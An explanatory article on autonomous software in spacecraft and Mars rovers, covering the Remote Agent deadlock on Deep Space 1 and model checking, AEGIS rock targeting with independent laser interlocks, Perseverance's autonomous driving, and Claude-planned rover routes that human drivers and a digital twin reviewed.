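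A Mars rover usually waits many hours for new instructions. Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2024) explain in *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* that the team normally sends commands once per Martian day, or sol, in the morning when Earth is in the rover's sky. If the rover drives that day, the team needs pictures from the new location before it can choose rocks to study there, so those commands usually go out on the next sol. Unless software on the rover can choose a target, the rover may have daylight and power left after a drive but nothing to measure.

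### Stopping and waiting for Earth

A rover parked on firm ground can usually stay there safely, so stopping is a good response to most faults. When a reading passes a set limit, the software ends the activity and leaves the rover where it is until people have studied the data and sent new commands. For more general faults, spacecraft have a safe mode. They drop their planned activities, keep their power and temperature at safe levels, and wait for instructions.

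Wildfires near Los Angeles closed JPL in January 2025, leaving the Mars rover Perseverance without its operators. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that rover operations stopped for 12 days and then resumed. An underwater vehicle stranded beneath an ice shelf, or a reactor that needs constant cooling, could not have waited that long.

Limits can also be too strict. In December 2021, a sensor on Perseverance's arm measured a sideways force 1 newton above its limit, roughly the weight of a small apple, and the arm stopped. Nothing was broken. The force depended on the rover's tilt and temperature, and engineers had not allowed enough margin for either. They raised the limit, but similar stops in 2024 led them to design separate limits for stowing and unstowing the arm. Needless stops delay the rover's work. Maimone and colleagues say that recovering from one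 kind of interrupted drilling often takes one or more sols.

Perseverance had another set of stops in late 2024, on a 75-metre stretch of nearly featureless ground. The rover measures its own movement by tracking features between successive pictures, a method called visual odometry. The method worked 99.83% of the time over the mission, but this stretch produced 34 failures, or 42% of the total up to December 2025. The stretch was less than 0.2% of the distance the rover had driven, so the average success rate was a poor guide to how well the method would work there.

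Two drives stopped early. For the third, people switched off the usual response and required the method to succeed only once every 20 metres. The ground was firm, and the rover was designed to be able to free itself even if its wheels turned for 20 metres without moving it forward. Relaxing the limit this way was sensible because the new limit was still based on what the rover could withstand.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

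NASA launched the probe Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to try out new technology. One experiment, Remote Agent, gave software temporary control of the spacecraft. Operators gave it goals for a period of time instead of individual commands. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe Remote Agent's three parts in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

The planner turned the goals into a sequence of tasks that fitted the available resources. The executive carried out the plan by sending commands to the spacecraft, often running several tasks at once. A third program, Livingstone, compared the spacecraft's behaviour with its expected behaviour, diagnosed faults and sent the executive suggested repairs.

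The developers found and fixed 100 to 200 bugs over 18 months, mostly on fast, simplified simulators. Realistic test equipment was scarce and ran at normal speed, so they used it mainly for expected scenarios. A single command, sent by people on Earth or by the spacecraft's own fault protection, could disable Remote Agent completely.

Remote Agent took control just after 11 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, 17 May 1999, and handled a simulated instrument failure. By 7 a.m. on Tuesday something had gone wrong. The first sign, according to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), was that the software had not shut down the ion engine when it should have. The executive had stopped sending commands, although both the planner and Livingstone were working normally, as was the spacecraft. The team used low-level commands to collect information from the stuck program, then ended the experiment.

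By late Tuesday afternoon the engineers had found the bug. They wrote a fix, but mission managers decided not to send it because nobody had tested it enough and the problem seemed very unlikely to recur. On Friday, Remote Agent ran for another six hours with the bug still in place and met the remaining 30% of its objectives.

One failure in about 20 hours of flight was weak support for calling another failure very unlikely. If failures came at that average rate, a six-hour run would have about a 26% chance of another one. But the engineers now understood the exact timing that caused the failure, and a repeat would again have left the spacecraft healthy and let people take back control. Running with the known bug was therefore reasonable, and probably safer than sending an untested repair.

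### Two tasks waiting for each other

The failure was a deadlock, in which each of two tasks waits for something that only the other can provide. Task A had to wait for event 1 from task B and then send event 2. Task B did the reverse. Each event had a counter that rose by one whenever the event happened, and a task compared this counter with its own saved count to check whether it had missed an event.

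The order of the steps caused the problem. The counts here are only an example.

| Step | Task A | Task B | Counter for event 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds that its saved count equals the counter, so it decides to wait | Still working | 5 |
| 2 | Has not yet started to wait | Sends event 1 | 6 |
| 3 | Starts waiting for the next event 1 | Still working | 6 |
| 4 | Waits | Starts waiting for event 2 | 6 |

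Task B's signal in step 2 had no effect on A because A had not yet started waiting. Neither task could then continue, because A would send event 2 only after receiving another event 1, and B would send another event 1 only after receiving event 2.

The usual fix is a critical section, a group of steps that no other task can interrupt. If A's comparison and the start of its wait form a critical section, B's signal must come either before both or after both. If it comes before, A's comparison shows that the counter has changed, and A doesn't wait. If it comes after, it wakes A.

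Ordinary testing rarely exposes such a fault, because it occurs only when the signal arrives in the tiny gap between the two steps. Muscettola, who worked on the experiment, told the journalist John McHale that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate would be below about one run in 1,000, but only for flights that resemble the tests. Havelund and colleagues note that the order in which tasks run is very sensitive to the operating system and to whatever else the computer is doing. The deadlock appeared on the first day in space, so the flight conditions had probably made the dangerous order more likely.

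### What model checking found before launch

Model checking is a method that explores every possible ordering of a program's steps instead of trying some of them and hoping to meet the bad one. The number of orderings grows very quickly. Two tasks with n steps each can interleave in

(2n)! / (n!)²

ways. For ten steps each this is 184,756, and for 20 steps each it is about 138 billion.

A model checker does not have to run through all these orderings, because many of them lead to the same state, and it needs to explore what can follow from each state only once. Two ten-step tasks can be at only 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions, though the values of the program's variables multiply this number. If the checker finds a state that breaks a stated rule, it prints the steps that led there.

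In April and May 1997, two years before the flight, Havelund's group at NASA's Ames Research Center used the model checker SPIN on the part of Remote Agent's executive that prevented tasks from making conflicting demands, such as switching a camera on and off at the same time. The group reduced about 3,000 lines of the program to a 500-line model. Writing the model took about 12 person-weeks, but SPIN needed at most 20 seconds to explore each version of it.

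It found five errors. In one, a background program checked for changes, found none, and went to sleep. If a change came between the check and the sleep, the program missed it. The same gap stopped the executive in space.

The 1997 check did not cover the code that failed in flight, which programmers wrote after the study had ended. The group was testing the method and had neither the assignment nor the staff to check the whole executive. *Model Checking Programs* describes how the error reappeared in a sibling module.

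A model-checking result applies only to the code that the model represents, so even if SPIN found a dangerous gap in one program, a programmer could still write another one elsewhere. The team could have reduced this risk by searching the rest of the code for the same pattern, or by giving programmers one shared function that always made the comparison and started the wait together.

After the flight, the experiment team gave Havelund's group the source code without saying where the bug was. Half the group picked out about 700 suspicious lines, partly because some members recognised the pattern from 1997. The other half wrote a simplified version of the code in Java and ran a newer tool on it, which reported the deadlock two days after they started. This was a fair test of speed, but it was easier than finding the bug before launch because the group already knew there was an error and that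 it involved communication between the planner and the executive.

The method also depends on an accurate model. Havelund and colleagues admit that simplifying the program could have removed some errors. In the Java version, for instance, they made the event counter return to zero after two, because a counter without a limit gives the checker infinitely many states. As a result, three new events would look the same as none. The group later built a tool that replaced the counter with a record of whether two counts matched, and used an automated logic checker to justify the change.

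### How AEGIS chooses a rock

Remote Agent ran a whole spacecraft for a short time. AEGIS, a system that Mars rovers have used for years, only chooses which rocks to target with a laser instrument, called ChemCam on Curiosity and SuperCam on Perseverance. The laser turns a tiny spot of rock into glowing gas, and the colours of its light show which elements the rock contains.

AEGIS starts with a pair of images from the rover's navigation cameras, which together give the distance to each object. Software called Rockster finds edges where brightness changes sharply, then joins them and fills gaps to form closed outlines. AEGIS then measures each outlined object's size, shape, brightness, distance and orientation. It discards objects outside set limits, ranks the others and records the position of the best one so the laser can aim at it. JPL says a full run takes 150 to 450 seconds on the rover's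 133-megahertz processor.

Scientists define the best target before each run. Perseverance's standard settings favour light-coloured bedrock. Where there is none, AEGIS commonly picks a loose rock, but it sometimes outlines and picks a patch of pale soil between dark stones. Francis and colleagues report that this happens in a small minority of cases, more often where rocks are sparse or the soil looks rough.

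Sometimes AEGIS picks no target because every object is too small, out of range or at an uncertain distance. After one drive, the rover stopped on a slope with its camera pointing towards a low sun, and the poor light left no usable target. AEGIS did not have to guess, so the rover lost only one observation. On later sols, the team pointed the camera away from the west.

A second mode corrects the aim when people have already chosen a target. The direction of the rover's mast is uncertain by about 2 milliradians, or 6 millimetres at a distance of 3 metres, which is enough to miss a thin mineral vein. AEGIS takes a close-up picture, finds the vein and adjusts the aim by a few milliradians, which takes about a minute and a half.

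AEGIS chooses targets but doesn't run a full closed loop, because it doesn't use the laser results to decide which rock to measure next. Those results go to Earth, where scientists can use them to plan further measurements before the rover leaves. The settings favour bright bedrock over everything else in view, so anyone averaging the results would have to allow for preferential sampling.

### Checks before the laser fires

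SuperCam typically fires its laser about 300 times at each target, and the laser is strong enough to leave pits in titanium. Pointing the laser at the rover could damage the rover or its instruments. SuperCam itself could be damaged if it is pointed too near the sun.

AEGIS therefore removes any target too close to the direction of the sun. It also calculates whether the beam would pass through the rover, using the current positions of the arm and suspension. If the rover has driven or moved its arm since AEGIS chose a target, the software rejects that target, because the earlier calculation may no longer hold.

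The rover's main flight software then checks the commands again. It rejects any command to fire if the beam would cross the rover or a margin around it, whether a person or AEGIS chose the target. This second check protects the hardware if the first set of checks, which avoids wasted observations, is wrong. Laboratories need the same kind of interlock for an AI planner.

According to JPL, no action by AEGIS on Perseverance has ever triggered the second, independent set of checks. AEGIS had selected 293 targets for that rover by 11 May 2026, so by the 3/n rule the true rate of unsafe choices could still be as high as about 1%. That rate would be worrying if AEGIS's own checks were the only protection, but with the independent checks as well, the rover should lose only an observation if AEGIS makes an unsafe choice.

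### Measured accuracy on Curiosity and Perseverance

Before Curiosity had AEGIS, its team sometimes used spare time after a drive to fire the laser at a fixed angle and see what it hit. Raymond Francis of JPL said in a statement carried by Solar Daily that half of these shots hit soil.

*AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis et al., Science Robotics, 2017) compares AEGIS with this untargeted method over about 2.5 kilometres of new terrain. JPL has since published figures for a longer period.

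| | AEGIS | Untargeted pointing |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the preferred material, first year | over 93% | about 24% |
| Hit the preferred material, first four years | over 86% | under 20% |
| Hit rock of any kind, first four years | over 90% | under 40% |

AEGIS did far better than fixed pointing in both periods, so favorable terrain doesn't explain its early success. But the 24% is an estimate of what fixed pointing would have hit, since the two methods were not alternated on Mars. The scores measure whether AEGIS found the kind of material scientists had asked for, not whether a geologist looking at the same picture would have preferred another rock.

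Curiosity's laser shots per sol rose from 255 to 311 after the team began using AEGIS. JPL calls this a 25% increase, although it works out to 22%. AEGIS had chosen 596 targets for Curiosity by May 2026. One had the highest chlorine concentration ChemCam had ever measured, and the scientists followed up with further measurements.

On Perseverance, AEGIS has been most useful when the rover is covering a lot of ground. During one 83-sol journey in 2024, SuperCam measured 112 targets. People chose half of them and AEGIS chose the other half. AEGIS mostly used time after a drive, so its extra measurements didn't replace any that people had planned. In another case, its results showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry scientists wanted, so the team moved on without spending time on a sample.

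### What Perseverance decides while driving

Choosing the wrong rock wastes a few minutes of laser time, but a bad drive can end a mission. The rover Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. People on Earth therefore plan each route as a series of waypoints but leave some of the steering to the rover.

In its main autonomous mode, Perseverance builds a map from its camera images as it drives, and steers around hazards and around keep-out zones that people have marked in advance. A more cautious mode makes the same map but stops at an obstacle instead of going around it. In a third mode, the rover follows a path sent from Earth. In a table, Maimone and colleagues report that 75% of the distance driven was in the main autonomous mode and 23% was on a path sent from Earth. They also write that over 90% of driving has been autonomous, and they do not explain the difference.

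The autonomous mode has operating limits too. At first, the software did not plan paths with a tilt above 16 degrees, a cautious limit based on how a test rover performed in pure sand. This worked on the crater floor, but steep or rocky ground made autonomous driving impossible for two months in 2024. Engineers ran many simulated drives with randomly varied conditions before raising the limit.

New driving software reached the rover in August 2025, before the team had finished testing it, because the full-size test rover on Earth had lost some of its wheel motors to another experiment. Managers allowed the update but kept the untested features switched off until engineers could check them, which took months.

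The rover's estimate of its position also becomes less certain on long drives, as an AUV's does. In February 2026, Perseverance corrected its position by matching its pictures to an orbital map stored on board. It did the calculation on a fast commercial processor whose memory had begun to fail, with at least 46 unreliable bits. The software therefore avoids the known bad areas and repeats the calculation until two answers agree to within about 10 centimetres. On the first full attempt, one calculation failed and the next two gave identical answers.

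The repeats guard against random memory faults but would not reveal a mistake in the orbital map.

### The routes that Claude planned

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove two routes whose waypoints came from Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude produced the waypoints on Earth before the drives, and Perseverance's own software did the steering on Mars. Some press reports wrongly said that an AI drove the rover. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* (2026), for example, credits the model with both planning and executing the route.

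| Task | Where | Who or what did it |
|---|---|---|
| Studying orbital images and placing waypoints | Earth | Claude |
| Correcting the route | Earth | Human rover drivers |
| Testing the commands in simulation | Earth | JPL engineers, using a digital twin |
| Steering around obstacles between waypoints | Mars | The rover's navigation software |

Claude received data on the slope of the ground and high-resolution images from a satellite orbiting Mars. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL's engineers also supplied information gathered over years of driving the rover. The model identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then built a path from ten-metre segments. It reviewed its own route, suggested changes and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format made for Mars rovers.

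Claude's self-review may have improved the route, but people and separate software verified it. JPL's drivers made a few small changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level images that Claude had not seen showed sand ripples on both sides more clearly than the orbital images had, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely.

Anthropic's account shows that the drivers changed the plan using at least one useful source of pictures that the model lacked. JPL's announcement, however, says that the AI used the same imagery as human planners, and its summary says that the AI created the route without their input. Giving the model the drivers' pictures would be an obvious improvement, but it would also make the drivers' review less independent, since both would then rely on the same evidence.

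### Trying the commands on a digital twin

Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through JPL's digital twin of Perseverance. The simulation, which covered more than 500,000 variables, tested whether the commands would work with the rover's flight software, predicted the rover's position along the route and checked for hazards. The team uses the same simulation every day, so the check was already established before these drives.

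A digital twin is good at finding commands that are badly written or would send the rover somewhere the planner didn't intend. It is less good at finding hazards that are missing from its terrain data. In 2024, Perseverance's team expected a hill called Summerland Trail to be easy because it was only moderately steep and looked like ground the rovers had crossed before. The soil turned out to be much looser, and the wheels slipped so badly that many drives stopped early. Any simulation that assumed firmer soil would also have predicted an easy climb. The number of variables in a simulation is therefore a poor measure of how well it represents the ground.

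Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second, with no reported trouble. The two drives show that a language model can write a usable route when people and software check it, but they give little evidence of how often its routes would be unsafe without those checks. The rover's navigation software could also steer around an obstacle that Claude had missed.

Anthropic says that JPL's engineers expect Claude to cut planning time in half, but neither organisation has published a comparison of Claude's routes with those that people planned for the same ground. Engineers could easily start one on Earth by giving Claude the information available before past drives and counting the hazards in its routes that the human drivers avoided.

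### Planning in 2026

Claude's route planning still seems to be at the trial stage. In August 2026, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) described AI route planning as a tool that NASA was testing, and gave only the December drives as examples.

Another planner, Perseverance's On Board Planner, has been running on the rover itself, where it decides when to carry out activities (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). A fixed timetable made on Earth has to allow for slow drives, so the rover may sit idle for half an hour if people reserve 90 minutes for a drive that takes 60. Software that can change the schedule as the rover works can use that time or let the rover sleep to save energy.

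Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the planner, which JPL delivered in late 2023, has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%. It arrived 24 years after Remote Agent planned its own work on Deep Space 1. Remote Agent had only two short runs, whereas this planner has been used long enough on an operating mission to encounter a wide range of conditions. The productivity gain doesn't show how often the planner makes a poor schedule, but a poor schedule should mainly waste time as long as separate software still stops the rover when it reaches a limit.
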